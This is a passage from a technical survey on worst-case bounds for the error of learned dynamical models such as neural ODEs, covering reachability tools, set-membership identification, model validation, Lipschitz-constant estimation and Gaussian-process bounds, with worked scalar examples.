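For the plant ẋ = 0.01x and the model ẋ = −0.01x, the same method correctly fails to prove that the plant stays in [−1, 1] forever. Here δ = 0.02 on [−1, 1] and μ = −0.01, so the bound on the trajectory error grows towards 2, while the boundary is only 1 away from the equilibrium. For a start at 0.1, the method guarantees that the plant stays in [−1, 1] for 64 units of time, and the plant actually leaves after about 230. In general, when a contracting model has its equilibrium at the centre of a ball of radius r, the method can prove that the plant never leaves the ball only if δ is smaller than |μ|r.

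One can also add and subtract f(y) instead of g(x). The vector-field error then matters only along the model's trajectory, which one can compute in advance and check against D. But the growth rate is then the plant's, which is unknown. Kapela and Zgliczynski (2007) prove both versions for perturbed differential equations in *A Lohner-type algorithm for control systems and ordinary differential inclusions*. For a learned model, the version with g(x) is usually more practical because its growth rate comes from known weights.

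Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2021), in *Model Error Propagation via Learned Contraction Metrics for Safe Feedback Motion Planning*, build the domain check into a robot's planner. Their trusted domain is a union of balls around the training points, each of which pairs a state with a control input. The planner extends a path piece by piece with the learned model and computes a tube around each new piece. If the tube leaves the trusted domain or touches an obstacle, the planner rejects the piece and tries another. The check must also allow for the controller's corrections, because a control input far from the training data is outside the domain even when the state is close to it.

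Their error bound at each point is the error at a training point plus a constant times the distance from it, so paths near the data have narrower tubes. But a robot that drifts from its planned path may meet a larger model error, which pushes it further away. This feedback reduces the contraction rate in their formula by an amount proportional to the constant. If the model's error changes too quickly from place to place, no contraction remains and the tube grows exponentially. Larger balls give the planner more room but contain larger errors. Chou and colleagues estimate the constant statistically, so their guarantee for the real system holds only with a stated probability.

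### How reachability tools handle the disturbance

The simplest way to use an existing verifier is to compute the model's reachable sets and widen each one by the bound on the trajectory error at that time. If the widened sets lie inside both the safe set and D, the plant is safe. This works with any tool that verifies neural ODEs, but it applies one growth rate and one δ to the whole reachable tube.

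Tools that handle differential inclusions directly divide the time span into short steps. In the algorithm of Kapela and Zgliczynski, each step begins with a rough enclosure, a set that provably contains every perturbed solution throughout the step. The algorithm then advances the unperturbed model and uses the enclosure to bound the growth rate and the effect of the disturbance. Adding that effect to the model's set gives the starting set for the next step. For a fitted model, one can check the enclosure against D at every step. The enclosure gets harder to find as steps get larger, and on a simple oscillator their program could not find one for steps longer than about 0.8 time units.

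Running an ordinary verifier for every constant value of the error does not cover errors that vary over time. Kapela and Zgliczynski show this with the equations ẋ = y, ẏ = −x, whose solutions move in circles. A small constant added to the right-hand side only shifts the centre of the circle, so all solutions stay bounded. But if the added term is ε sin t, it has the same frequency as the oscillation, and the amplitude grows without limit. The vector-field error of a fitted model also varies over time, because the state keeps moving to places where the error is different. If a plant differed from the circular model by an outward error of length δ all round the circle, it would drift outward at exactly δ per unit of time, so the bound δt cannot be improved for that model.

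Even when every step is sound, the tube is usually larger than necessary, partly because a single growth rate has to cover the worst state in a region. *A Linear Differential Inclusion for Contraction Analysis to Known Trajectories* (2024) describes methods that simulate one trajectory and let a ball around it expand or contract at a rate obtained from the logarithmic norm. Earlier versions bounded this norm over every Jacobian that could occur in the region. The paper instead uses a set of matrices tailored to comparisons with the simulated trajectory, which gives a tighter rate.

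Another reason is that a single number δ treats all state variables alike. In the cruise control models, for example, the hand-written equation for position has no error, but a ball-shaped bound ignores this. Kapela and Zgliczynski compare the logarithmic norm with a method that tracks each variable separately, on an oscillator with a disturbance of 0.1 in only one of its two equations. Over a step of 0.1, the logarithmic norm gives an error bound of 0.01 for both variables. The separate method gives 0.0005 for the variable whose equation has no disturbance and almost exactly 0.01 for the other. With equal disturbances in both equations, the separate method was better for steps shorter than about 0.66 and worse for longer ones.

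Some verifiers do not accept a disturbance term. For this reason, Edwards, Giacobbe and Abate (2023), in *On the Trade-off Between Efficiency and Precision of Neural Abstraction*, could not use GoTube or NNV, two tools for neural ODEs. They instead converted their networks into other kinds of model that older tools could analyse.

### Proving δ when the true equations are known

Sometimes f is a known but awkward formula, and people fit a network to it because the network is easier to analyse. They can then prove the error bound δ instead of assuming it. Neural abstractions were designed for this case.

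Abate and colleagues alternate between two programs. One trains a network N on sampled values of f. The other, a solver that checks formulas over whole regions, searches for a state in the region where ‖f(x) − N(x)‖ exceeds the chosen limit. If it finds one, that state joins the training data and the network trains again. If it proves that no such state exists, the limit holds throughout the region. Because the network's activation functions are piecewise linear, it divides the region into polyhedra with a linear equation in each. SpaceEx, a tool for such systems, then computes the reach tube with the error included.

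On a jet engine model, Flow*, an established verifier that works on f directly, took 1.3 seconds, and the neural abstraction took 215 seconds. But on three models whose vector fields have infinite slope at some point, such as a water tank with ẋ = 1.5 − √x, Flow* could not produce a result, and the neural abstractions succeeded in 19 to 59 seconds. This is possible because the trajectory bounds use the growth rate of the network and only the size of the error, so f needs no finite Lipschitz constant.

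Edwards and colleagues studied how the type of network affects the result. The table shows averages over ten runs for one of the models with infinite slope. This model has two variables, and neither variable's rate of change exceeds 2 in the region. The error bound is the sum of the bounds for the two variables.

| Network | Error bound | Pieces | Total time | Time for the tube alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
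| Piecewise constant | 1.97 | 73 | 33 s | 16 s |
| Piecewise linear | 0.12 | 24 | 86 s | 4 s |
| Smooth (sigmoid) | 0.08 | 1 | 368 s | 266 s |

The piecewise constant network was the quickest to produce, but its error was about as large as the vector field itself, and its tube took longer to compute than the piecewise linear network's. A simpler model is not necessarily easier to verify once its error is included. Edwards and colleagues also compute a separate error bound for each piece, and these bounds are often much smaller than the bound for the whole region.

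They also applied the method to a neural ODE. Flow* took 205 seconds to analyze the original network and at most 138 seconds for each of the three abstractions. The neural ODE had been trained on data from another two-dimensional system, but the proven error bound of 0.2 for the piecewise linear and smooth abstractions limits their distance from the neural ODE, not from that system.

The solver is the bottleneck in this approach. *Certified Neural Approximations of Nonlinear Dynamics* (Mathiesen, Vertovec et al., 2025) avoids this bottleneck by dividing the region into boxes. In each box, it replaces f with a linear approximation plus an interval that provably contains the remainder. A neural network verifier then checks whether the network stays within the error limit of every value this allows. If the check fails at some state, the method tests that state on the true f. If the error there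 exceeds the limit, the state is a counterexample. Otherwise, the method tries a smaller box.

On networks with three layers of 64 units, this method certified all ten test systems, the largest with seven variables, in at most 95 seconds each. The older solver exceeded its one-hour limit on eight of them. On the water tank, this method took 0.56 seconds, while the older solver took 459 seconds.

Another of their experiments shows how a low loss differs from a bound. A network that predicted 50 steps of a trajectory had a mean squared error of 0.002 on validation data, which corresponds to a typical error of about 0.045. The method still found 29 states where the error exceeded 0.1, though it certified that limit on 99.03% of the region. Mathiesen and colleagues suggest restricting a system to the certified part as its valid domain. But a small uncertified hole in that domain can invalidate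 the first-exit argument if the tube passes through it.

Certifying large networks is still slow. Mathiesen and colleagues trained a network with 4.2 million parameters on trajectories of the Lorenz system and compressed it into one with about 67,000. Proving that the two differ by at most 0.6 took 89 hours. This result also compares one network with another.

Known equations can also be used to bound the trajectory error directly. Sayed, Meyer and Ghazel (2025), in *Bridging Neural ODE and ResNet*, compare a neural ODE with a residual network, a common type of layered network that amounts to a single Euler step of the same equation. The step goes from u to u + f(u), where f here is the neural ODE's vector field. By Taylor's theorem, the two outputs differ by half the trajectory's second derivative, f′(x)f(x)/2, at some unknown moment between 0 and 1. (The moment may differ for each state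 variable, but the box they compute covers all of them.) They enclose every state that the neural ODE passes through, bound this expression over the enclosure, and add the resulting set of errors to one network's output set to get a guarantee for the other.

In a five-dimensional example, the error in each variable was at most 0.064. An older bound multiplies this by (e^L − 1)/L, the same factor as in the Grönwall bound, which gives 0.64 for L = 3.62. The older bound also allows that much error in every variable and in both directions, so its error set has about 16 million times the volume of the new one. The output sets of both networks fitted inside the safe set with the new error set, but neither did with the old one.

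The method saves little work when the goal is to verify the neural ODE, since the first step already encloses all the neural ODE's trajectories. It is more useful for someone who has analysed the neural ODE and wants a result about the residual network.

In all of these cases, the proof requires evaluating or bounding f at every state in a region. Mathiesen and colleagues do not need an exact formula for f, but they do need linear functions that provably lie above and below it. If a machine is known only from recordings, a solver cannot check whether the error exceeds δ at some state.

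## How did control engineers bound model error before neural networks?

Control engineers had to bound the errors of fitted models long before neural ODEs existed, and they knew that recorded data alone could not provide a bound. Milanese and Novara (2004) explain in *Set Membership identification of nonlinear systems* that one can conclude nothing about a model's error without assumptions about the plant and the noise.

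### Keeping every model that fits

Set-membership identification treats noise as unknown but bounded, assuming a limit on its size but nothing about its probability distribution. The engineer keeps every model in a chosen class that could have produced the data with noise inside that limit. If the limit is correct and the class contains the plant, the plant is one of the models kept, so any property that holds for all of them also holds for the plant.

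A case with one unknown number shows how this works. Suppose the plant is

x⁺ = ax + w, with |w| ≤ 0.1

where x⁺ is the state one time step after x, w is the noise and a is unknown. If the state moves from 1 to 0.85, a must lie between 0.75 and 0.95. If it later moves from 2 to 1.54, then 2a lies between 1.44 and 1.64, so a lies between 0.72 and 0.82. Only values between 0.75 and 0.82 fit both measurements.

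A measurement at state x confines a to an interval of width 0.2/|x|, so measurements at larger |x| narrow a more. A measurement at x = 0.1 gives an interval of width 2. More data can shrink the set of consistent models but never enlarge it.

Suppose the engineer wants to prove that a state starting between −1 and 1 stays there. After the first measurement, a could still be 0.95, so the state could move from 1 to 1.05 and the proof fails. After both measurements, the state can reach at most 0.82 + 0.1 = 0.92 in one step, so the proof succeeds for every remaining value of a. The state eventually stays within about 0.1/(1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.56 of zero.

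### Envelopes for an unknown function

Milanese and Novara extended this idea to plants whose equations have no known form. Besides a noise limit ε, they assume that the gradient of the unknown function f has length at most γ throughout the region of interest, which makes γ a Lipschitz constant of the plant. A measurement yₜ at the point xₜ then restricts f everywhere, because f(xₜ) is at most yₜ + ε and f can rise by at most γ per unit of distance. Every measurement therefore puts a cone-shaped ceiling above f and a matching floor below it. The lowest ceiling and the highest floor form an envelope:

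upper(x) = min over t of (yₜ + ε + γ‖x − xₜ‖)

lower(x) = max over t of (yₜ − ε − γ‖x − xₜ‖)

Milanese and Novara prove that no tighter bounds follow from these assumptions. The envelope is at most 2ε wide at a data point and widens by up to 2γ per unit of distance from it. They use the envelope for functions that predict a plant's next output from its recent outputs and inputs, but the same formulas apply to measured rates of change.

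In the scalar example, suppose the engineer has perfect measurements of the plant −x + x³ everywhere between −0.5 and 0.5, where the steepest slope has magnitude 1. With γ = 1, the envelope at x = 1.2 runs from −1.08 to 0.33, which excludes the plant's true rate of change, 0.528. Raising γ to 3.32, the plant's slope at x = 1.2, widens the envelope to between −2.70 and 1.95. It now contains the true rate but is too wide to show whether the state moves inward or outward.

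To choose γ, Milanese and Novara compute the smallest value consistent with the data at each noise level. They then pick a larger value, guided by slopes estimated from the data or from an approximation such as a neural network. In the scalar example, γ = 1 passes this check because the data come only from the interval where that bound holds.

Computation is another limit. Novara and Milanese's 2000 conference paper, also titled *Set membership identification of nonlinear systems*, says the tightest bounds take a lot of computation in high-dimensional spaces and proposes looser ones that use neural networks and need less. The envelope also covers only one prediction step, and in *Model Quality in Identification of Nonlinear Systems*, Milanese and Novara warn that minimising the prediction error does not guarantee even a bounded error in simulations of future behaviour.

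### A nominal model and a set of perturbations

In robust control, which designs controllers to tolerate model error, engineers describe the plant with a nominal model and an uncertainty set. *Model Validation* (Smith and Doyle, 1992) presents the standard form, in which the nominal model is linear and is connected in a feedback loop to an unknown system Δ. Δ can be any stable linear system that, after scaling, amplifies no signal by more than a factor of 1. The model also includes noise of limited energy. The designer then tries to prove that the controller works for every allowed Δ.

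The feedback loop matters because added noise alone cannot represent a loss of stability. Take the model ẋ = −0.01x, whose plant was really ẋ = 0.01x. If the engineer adds a disturbance of size at most 0.02, a state that starts within 2 of zero stays there. If the engineer instead writes

ẋ = −0.01x + 0.02Δx, with |Δ| ≤ 1

then the error grows with the state, and Δ = 1 gives the unstable plant exactly. The standard stability test multiplies the gains around the loop and requires the result to be below 1. Here it is 0.02/0.01 = 2, so the test correctly fails. With 0.005Δx in place of 0.02Δx the result would be 0.5, and every plant in the set would be stable.

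Such a proof covers the physical plant only if the plant belongs to the uncertainty set, and Smith and Doyle knew of no systematic way to choose the set's size. The choice is difficult partly because an engineer can attribute the same mismatch to noise or to the perturbation. In the one-parameter case, a move from 1 to 0.85 fits both a = 0.85 with no noise and a = 0.8 with noise of 0.05.

### Refuting an uncertainty set

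Smith and Doyle therefore asked only whether some combination of allowed perturbation and allowed noise makes the model reproduce a recorded output exactly. If no combination does, the recording refutes the model together with its uncertainty set. Otherwise, a later experiment may still refute them. Engineers call this test model validation, but Smith and Doyle consider the name misleading because it is "never possible to validate a model, only to invalidate it."

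Their version of the test uses measurements converted to the frequency domain. Poolla, Khargonekar and colleagues (1994), in *A time-domain approach to model validation*, showed how to apply such a test directly to signals recorded over time, with algorithms practical to compute. *Validation of continuous-time control models by finite experimental data* (1995) covers continuous-time models that must be tested against a finite number of samples. Someone who fits a neural ODE also has a continuous-time model and a finite number of samples, although the 1995 method applies to a standard class of robust control models.

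The one-parameter case shows that an assumed noise limit can pass the test and still be wrong. If the engineer assumes a limit of 0.05 instead of 0.1, the first measurement requires a to lie between 0.80 and 0.90, and the second requires it to lie between 0.745 and 0.795. No value satisfies both, so the data refute the limit. With a limit of 0.055, the ranges overlap between 0.795 and 0.7975, and the test passes. But if the true value is a = 0.8, the noise in the second measurement was −0.06, which exceeds the assumed limit, and the remaining range excludes the true value. A limit just large enough to pass leaves the narrowest range of models, so the result looks most precise when the limit may well be too small.

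Whether a measurement can refute an error bound also depends on where the engineer takes it. In the scalar example, the fitted line's error at x = 0.7 is 0.238, so a single accurate measurement there refutes the bound of 0.05 for any region that includes that state, but no accurate measurement between −0.5 and 0.5 can refute it.

### Reachable sets for all consistent models

Matrix-zonotope reachability uses the result of set-membership identification to compute a reach tube. A zonotope is the set of all points you can get by starting at a centre and adding fixed vectors, each multiplied by any number from −1 to 1. A box is a simple example. Multiplying a zonotope by a matrix or adding two zonotopes gives another zonotope, so working with them takes little computation even in high dimensions. A matrix zonotope has the same form, with matrices in place of vectors.

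Alanwar, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Data-Driven Reachability Analysis from Noisy Data*, start with linear plants x⁺ = Ax + Bu + w, where u is the control input and A and B are unknown matrices. They place the recorded states side by side as the columns of a matrix X₋, the inputs in U₋ and the next states in X₊. The noise in the recordings is unknown, but it lies in a known matrix zonotope 𝓦. The set

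𝓜 = (X₊ − 𝓦) [X₋; U₋]†

then contains every pair (A, B) that fits the data, where [X₋; U₋] is the matrix with X₋ above U₋ and † denotes the pseudoinverse, the least-squares version of a matrix inverse. The formula requires the rows of the stacked matrix to be linearly independent, which means that the states and inputs must have varied in every direction. An engineer can check this from the data.

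At each time step, the algorithm multiplies the current reachable set and the set of allowed inputs by every matrix in 𝓜, then adds the noise set. The result contains the true reachable set because the true matrices are in 𝓜.

The set 𝓜 is usually larger than necessary. For the two measurements of the one-parameter plant, the formula gives values of a from 0.726 to 0.846, although only those from 0.75 to 0.82 fit, because it allows combinations of noise that no single plant could explain. To reach 0.846, for example, both noise values must be −0.1, but then the first measurement implies a = 0.95 and the second implies a = 0.82. Alanwar and colleagues remove such combinations with constrained matrix zonotopes, which take longer to compute. Their method can also include known facts, such as which states do not influence each other or the ranges of certain matrix entries.

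Nonlinear plants require more assumptions. If the plant is a polynomial, the same formula works with powers and products of the states in place of the states, as long as the engineer's list of terms includes every term in the true equation. SINDy, the equation-building method that failed on the Duffing system when its list lacked the cubic term, has the same requirement.

When the form of a plant's dynamics is unknown, the method of Alanwar and colleagues fits a local linear model at each time step and bounds its error using the largest mismatches between the model and the data. It then adds a margin for states that lie between data points. This margin depends on the plant's Lipschitz constant and on the covering radius, the greatest distance from any reachable state-input pair to the nearest data point.

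Alanwar and colleagues acknowledge that both numbers are hard to obtain. The covering radius even depends on the reachable set the method is meant to find. For data spread evenly over the region, they suggest estimating the slope bound as the steepest slope between any two data points, and the covering radius as the largest distance from a data point to its nearest neighbour. The data in the scalar example do not meet this condition when the plant can start at 1.2. The estimated slope would be about 1 instead of 3.32, and the estimated radius would be tiny, although the data point nearest to 1.2 is 0.7 away.

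The noise limit can be a problem even for linear plants. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Conformalized Data-Driven Reachability Analysis with PAC Guarantees* that engineers choose this limit from data or by judgement, and that the guarantee holds only if the limit covers every value the noise takes. No finite limit covers every possible value of normally distributed noise.

### The smallest uncertainty that covers the recordings

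Setting the noise limit too high leaves too many models that fit the data, and setting it too low may leave none. *Reachset-Conformant System Identification* (Lützow and Althoff, 2024) avoids guessing the limit by keeping one nominal model and using the data to determine how much uncertainty to add.

Control engineers aim for reachset conformance. A test case consists of a starting state and a sequence of inputs. A model is reachset-conformant if, for every test case and at every time step, its reachable set contains every output that the plant can produce. The plant then cannot produce an output that the model cannot reach, so safety proofs for the model also hold for the plant. *Guarantees for Real Robotic Systems* (2021) applies this definition to physical robots.

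The engineer first decides where uncertainty may enter, for instance in the starting state, in the inputs or as an added disturbance. Each uncertainty set is a zonotope with fixed directions and unknown lengths. Lützow and Althoff approximate the model by a linear one along each recorded run. Requiring every measurement to lie in the reachable set then gives linear constraints on the unknown lengths and some auxiliary variables. The total size of the reachable sets is also linear in the lengths, so a linear program can find the smallest sets that cover all the recordings. The nominal model can come from physics, have unknown parameters or come entirely from data. In the last two cases, the search for a model may miss the best one, but a final run of the linear program still ensures that the chosen model covers the recordings.

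For the one-parameter plant, least squares gives the nominal model x⁺ = 0.786x. Its errors on the two measurements are 0.064 and −0.032, so the smallest disturbance limit that covers both is 0.064. If the true plant has a = 0.8 and noise of up to 0.1, it can move from 1 to 0.9, but the model's reachable set ends at 0.85. More recordings could raise the limit, but the engineer cannot tell from them whether the largest disturbance has occurred. Lützow and Althoff say that one can check conformance on the given samples but cannot prove it in general. A proof that uses this model therefore relies on the recordings having captured the extremes, rather than on a noise limit assumed in advance, as in a set-membership proof.

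Lützow and Althoff also require the later verification to use the same reachability algorithm that established conformance, or one that over-approximates more. If the engineer established conformance using over-approximated reachable sets, some measurements may lie inside those sets but outside the exact ones. A more precise algorithm could then compute sets that exclude these measurements.

Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff (2026), in *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees*, extend the method to stricter kinds of conformance. Reachable sets treat each time step separately, so they can combine outputs that never occur in the same run. In their example, the angle of a pendulum at rest jumps by either +c or −c and then stays there. Both values are reachable at each of the next two steps, but no run goes from +c to −c. Trace conformance requires the model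 to reproduce each whole sequence of outputs, so it also supports proofs about the order of events. Simulation conformance requires it to reproduce the states as well, so someone has to measure them.

All three kinds lead to linear programs. The method also compensates for the error of the linear approximation, so that the nonlinear model itself covers the recordings. When measurements are noisy, the guarantees apply to the measured values rather than the true states. Lützow and colleagues also bound the probability that the model fails to cover a new run.

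### What a neural ODE gives up

Lützow and colleagues require only that the nominal model be twice continuously differentiable. A neural ODE with tanh activations meets this requirement once a suitable solver converts it to a discrete-time model. Engineers can then add an uncertainty set to it as they would to a physical model, but they can no longer draw conclusions about states far from the data.

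Suppose the engineer in the scalar example knows that the plant has the form ẋ = θ₁x + θ₂x³ and can measure rates of change to within 0.01. Two readings, at x = 0.25 and x = 0.5, determine the rate at x = 1.2 to within about 0.48. If the readings are exact, that rate must lie between 0.05 and 1.01. The engineer can then conclude that the state moves outward at x = 1.2 without having measured anything beyond x = 0.5, which would not be possible with a flexible neural network.

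A network's consistent set, meaning all the weights that fit the data, is also much harder to compute. In linear and polynomial models the unknown coefficients enter linearly, so one matrix formula encloses all the values that fit. A network's weights enter nonlinearly, and many different weights produce the same function. Even if the set were known exactly, verifying against every network in it would usually be inconclusive, because some of them would have unsafe dynamics where data are missing.

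Flexible models are also harder to refute. Two measurements were enough to refute a linear plant model with a noise limit of 0.05, but a large network can fit almost any recording, so a good fit is little evidence that the network is accurate elsewhere. To get a worst-case bound, an engineer has to limit how quickly the network's error can change between data points, for example with a Lipschitz constant.

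## When can finite data give a worst-case bound on model error?

When engineers know a machine only from recordings, they have to derive the error bound δ from a finite number of measurements, and no number of measurements is enough by itself. Suppose the engineer in the scalar example measures the plant's rate of change without noise at 11 evenly spaced states: −0.5, −0.4 and so on up to 0.5. Since sin(10πx) is zero at all of them, the plant could be

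ẋ = −x + x³ + A sin(10πx)

for any number A, and the measurements would be exactly the same. With A = 1, the fitted line's error at x = 0.05 would be 0.99 instead of 0.007. Halving the spacing doesn't help, because sin(20πx) is zero at all the new points too. For every finite data set, there is a function that is zero at the data points and as large as one likes somewhere between them.

A test set can give a probabilistic bound on the average error. *Data-Efficient System Identification via Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2024) points out that Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far a sample average is likely to be from the true average, applies to the mean squared error on independent test data. But the average can be small even if the error is large at a few states, and the plant may visit those states.

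A bound that holds everywhere therefore needs an assumption about how f behaves between measurements, usually a limit on its slope. The term A sin(10πx) has slopes of up to about 31A. If the engineer knows that the slope of the error never exceeds 0.6 in magnitude, A must be smaller than 0.02.

### From data points to a whole region

Knuth, Chou and colleagues (2020), in *Planning with Learned Dynamics*, turn this assumption into a bound. Let L be a Lipschitz constant of the error f − g in the valid domain D, let b be the largest distance from any point of D to the nearest data point, and let e be the largest error at a data point. For a state x whose nearest data point is x̄, the error at x equals the error at x̄ plus the change in the error between the two. The error at x̄ is at most e, and the change is at most L times the distance, so

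‖f(x) − g(x)‖ ≤ Lb + e

If the plant has a control input, x includes both the state and the input. Milanese and Novara use the same reasoning to build envelopes for the plant's dynamics. Applying it to the error instead gives a tighter bound when the error changes more slowly than the dynamics do.

In the scalar example the error is x³ − 0.15x. On [−0.5, 0.5] its slope is at most 0.6, no state is more than 0.05 from a data point, and the largest error at a data point is 0.05. The bound is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.08, while the true maximum is 0.05. This bound is small enough for the earlier proof that no trajectory leaves the interval, because the model's trajectories move inward at a rate of 0.425 at either end. With 31 points instead of 11, the bound falls to 0.06.

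The engineer can also get a tighter bound from the same 11 points. The same reasoning gives a bound from any data point, not just the nearest, using that point's own error in place of e. Chou and colleagues therefore take the smallest of these bounds. In the scalar example, the result varies from state to state and never exceeds 0.057.

Extending the domain to [−1.2, 1.2] without new data raises L to 4.17 and b to 0.7. The bound becomes 2.97, while the true maximum error is 1.55. At x = 1.2 the model's rate of change is −1.02, so the plant's could be anywhere from −3.99 to 1.95, and the engineer correctly draws no conclusion about whether the state moves inward or outward. An engineer who kept L = 0.6 would get a bound of 0.47 and a false proof that the plant moves inward at x = 1.2 at a rate of at least 0.55, when it actually moves outward at 0.528.

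L can also be obtained by adding a Lipschitz constant of the plant to that of the network. *Data-Efficient System Identification via Lipschitz Neural Networks* does this, with training that keeps the network's constant below a known limit, and also allows for bounded measurement noise. The sum is safe but can be loose, because the slopes of a good model and its plant largely cancel in the error. In the scalar example, L becomes 1 + 0.85 = 1.85 instead of 0.6, which raises the error bound from 0.08 to 0.14.

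Collecting enough data is easiest when engineers can compute f on demand. *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (2026) considers a network that imitates a controller which solves an optimisation problem at every step. By the inequality, each state must lie within (δ − e)/(L₁ + L₂) of a sample, where L₁ and L₂ are the Lipschitz constants of the controller and the network. Engineers can run the controller at more states until this holds. L₁ is still difficult to establish, because the controller's output can change abruptly where different constraints take effect, and the paper establishes only local constants away from such places.

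### Estimating the Lipschitz constant

The obvious estimate of L, the steepest slope between any two sampled points, is unsafe because it is only a lower bound. By definition, no such slope exceeds L. For the 11 points, the steepest slope is 0.46, between the points at 0.4 and 0.5, while the true L is 0.6. Keslin (2026), in *A Proof of the Convergence a Lipschitz Upper Confidence Bound*, states that an upper bound cannot be estimated without sampling every point, because L is a maximum over all of them. Keslin instead gives a lower confidence bound that approaches L as the data grow.

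Knuth and colleagues try to infer how much steeper the unseen slopes are. They draw random pairs of points in batches and record the steepest slope in each batch. According to extreme value theory, as the batches grow, the distribution of these maxima can approach only one of three families, one of which, the reverse Weibull, has a finite upper end. They fit a reverse Weibull to the recorded maxima and take its upper end as the estimate of L. They then add a margin proportional to the standard error of the fit, chosen so that the result exceeds the true L with a probability of 0.975.

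This probability holds only in the limit of infinitely large batches, as they acknowledge. They check the fit with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which can reject a bad fit but cannot confirm that a good one extends to unsampled slopes. Suppose the error is very steep in a region that fills one ten-thousandth of the domain. With 1,000 random points, there is about a 90% chance that none lands there, in which case the steep region has no effect on the estimate.

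The plant must also be deterministic. If noise of size 0.001 affects each of two measurements taken 0.0001 apart, the slope between them can be wrong by 20. If the same state and input produce two different outcomes, the slope is infinite.

The least-squares regression estimator in *On the Sample Complexity of Lipschitz Constant Estimation* (Huang, Roberts and Calliess, 2023) avoids some of these problems. It adapts to various kinds of noise and takes less computation than earlier methods that converge to the true constant. Even when an estimator converges, though, its error on a given data set can still be unknown.

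*Data-Driven Model Invalidation for Unknown Lipschitz Continuous Systems via Abstraction* (2020) estimates a Lipschitz constant from sampled slopes, corrected for bounded noise, and gives a rule for how many samples to take. In any dimension, about 690 samples are enough to be 99.9% sure that fewer than 1% of pairs drawn from the same distribution have a slope steeper than the estimate. The rule does not limit how steep the slopes of those remaining pairs can be, which a worst-case bound would require.

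### Planning with the bound

Knuth and colleagues used their bound to plan robot movements in simulation. Their model predicts the next state instead of the rate of change, so δ limits its error over one time step. The planner only uses states and inputs close enough to the training data, and it checks that the controller can always correct for the last step's error. The controller makes this correction by choosing an input that the model predicts will bring the robot exactly to the next planned state. The real robot then ends up within δ of that state, so errors do not accumulate.

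Such corrections require at least as many control inputs as state variables, which rules out a machine with two state variables, position and speed, but only one motor force.

The safety guarantee depends on three Lipschitz constants, one for the model's error and one for each of the two parts of the network. If each estimate is independently high enough with probability 0.975, all three are high enough with probability 0.975³ ≈ 0.93. If they are, the guarantee covers every plan and all future time, whereas many probabilistic guarantees apply to one run at a time. The table compares the guaranteed bound on tracking error with the worst tracking error observed, and with the worst for a planner that used the same controller but ignored the model's error.

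| Simulated system | Training samples | Guaranteed error | Worst observed | Worst when ignoring model error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-dimensional example | 9,000 | 0.215 | 0.199 | 15.21 |
| Quadrotor, 6 state variables | 9 million | 0.134 | about 0.01 | 153 |
| Robot arm, 7 joints | 2,475 | 0.111 | 0.038 | 1.27 |

If anything, the comparison favours the simpler planner, because Knuth and colleagues also gave it a second model trained on more data and counted the smaller of its two errors.

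No run exceeded the guarantee, but the margin was sometimes small. In a separate test with a table in the arm's way, the worst error over 20 plans was 0.107, against a guarantee of 0.111. The correction at each step was also essential. When the robot in the two-dimensional example followed its plan without feedback, it drifted out of the trusted domain and the worst error reached 20.9.

The experiments support the planner more convincingly than they support the figure of 0.93. The estimate of L for the arm uses 275 additional samples, which make only 137 separate pairs. These pairs then have to be divided into batches, although the theory assumes that each batch is very large. The samples must also be drawn independently from the domain, which is easy in a simulation but requires putting a real machine into random states.

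### How the number of samples grows with dimension

A grid with a spacing of 0.1 over a region one unit wide in each dimension has 11 points in one dimension, 121 in two and 1.8 million in six. The largest distance from any point in the region to its nearest grid point also grows, from 0.05 in one dimension to 0.12 in six. Keeping it at 0.05 in six dimensions takes 26 points along each axis, or about 300 million in total.

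Inputs count as dimensions too. The quadrotor has six state variables and six inputs, so spreading its 9 million samples over a regular 12-dimensional grid would leave fewer than four values per axis. Halving the grid spacing would take 4,096 times as many samples.

Random sampling with noise requires even more samples. *Learned Lyapunov Shielding for Adaptive Control* (2026) analyses how well N random samples can certify a condition throughout a region of dimension d. Its bound on the remaining error combines the statistical error with the error of extrapolating between samples, and shrinks in proportion to N^(−1/(d+2)). Halving the bound takes 8 times as many samples in one dimension and 256 times as many in six.

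Estimating L can be even harder than covering the region, because two samples must fall near the steepest point and line up with the direction of steepest change. *Safe Approximate Dynamic Programming Via Kernelized Lipschitz Estimation* (2019) bounds the probability that the steepest sampled slope misses the true constant by more than a given tolerance. Under this bound, halving the tolerance in d dimensions takes 2^(2d−1) times as many samples, which is twice as many in one dimension and 2,048 times as many in six.

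These figures are for covering a whole region. The robot arm has 14 state and input variables but needed only 2,475 samples, because the samples were taken from an expert's trajectories and small random variations around them, and the planner stayed close to those. An engineer can avoid most of the sampling by accepting a small valid domain, provided the machine can operate entirely within it.

### Gaussian processes

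Many engineers use Gaussian processes instead of a single Lipschitz constant. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions. The function being modeled can be the plant's dynamics or the error of an existing model. The engineer chooses a kernel k(x, x′), which sets how strongly the function's values at states x and x′ are correlated. The kernel and the data together give a mean prediction m(x) and a standard deviation σ(x) at every state, and σ(x) is larger where data are sparse.

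For a safety proof, the engineer needs a factor β such that, with a chosen probability, |f(x) − m(x)| ≤ βσ(x) at every state at once. One version, used by Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, is

β = B + √(s log det(I + K/s) − 2s log p)

where s is the noise level, K is the matrix of kernel values between data points and p is the allowed probability of failure. B is an upper bound on the norm of f in the reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS), a space of functions built from the kernel. This norm measures how large and how rough a function is. A computer can work out everything else in the formula from the data and the engineer's settings, but B is a statement about the unknown function. With no noise, β is simply B.

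For the kernel min(x, x′), the norm of a function f with f(0) = 0 is the square root of ∫f′(x)²dx, which is simple enough to check by hand. In the scalar example, the norm of the error is 0.17 between 0 and 0.5 but 2.00 between 0 and 1.2. Suppose the engineer has exact data up to 0.5. The mean then stays at 0.05 beyond 0.5, and the standard deviation at x = 1.2 is √0.7 ≈ 0.84. With B = 0.17, the bound places the error at 1.2 between −0.09 and 0.19, but the true error is 1.55. With B = 2.00, the interval is −1.62 to 1.72, which contains the true error. B has the same role as L in the earlier bound, and data from [−0.5, 0.5] are equally uninformative about it.

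### Can anyone know the norm?

The dispute over B comes mainly from research on tuning controllers safely, where the SafeOpt algorithm tries only settings that are safe according to a Gaussian-process bound. Researchers also use the same bounds for learned dynamics.

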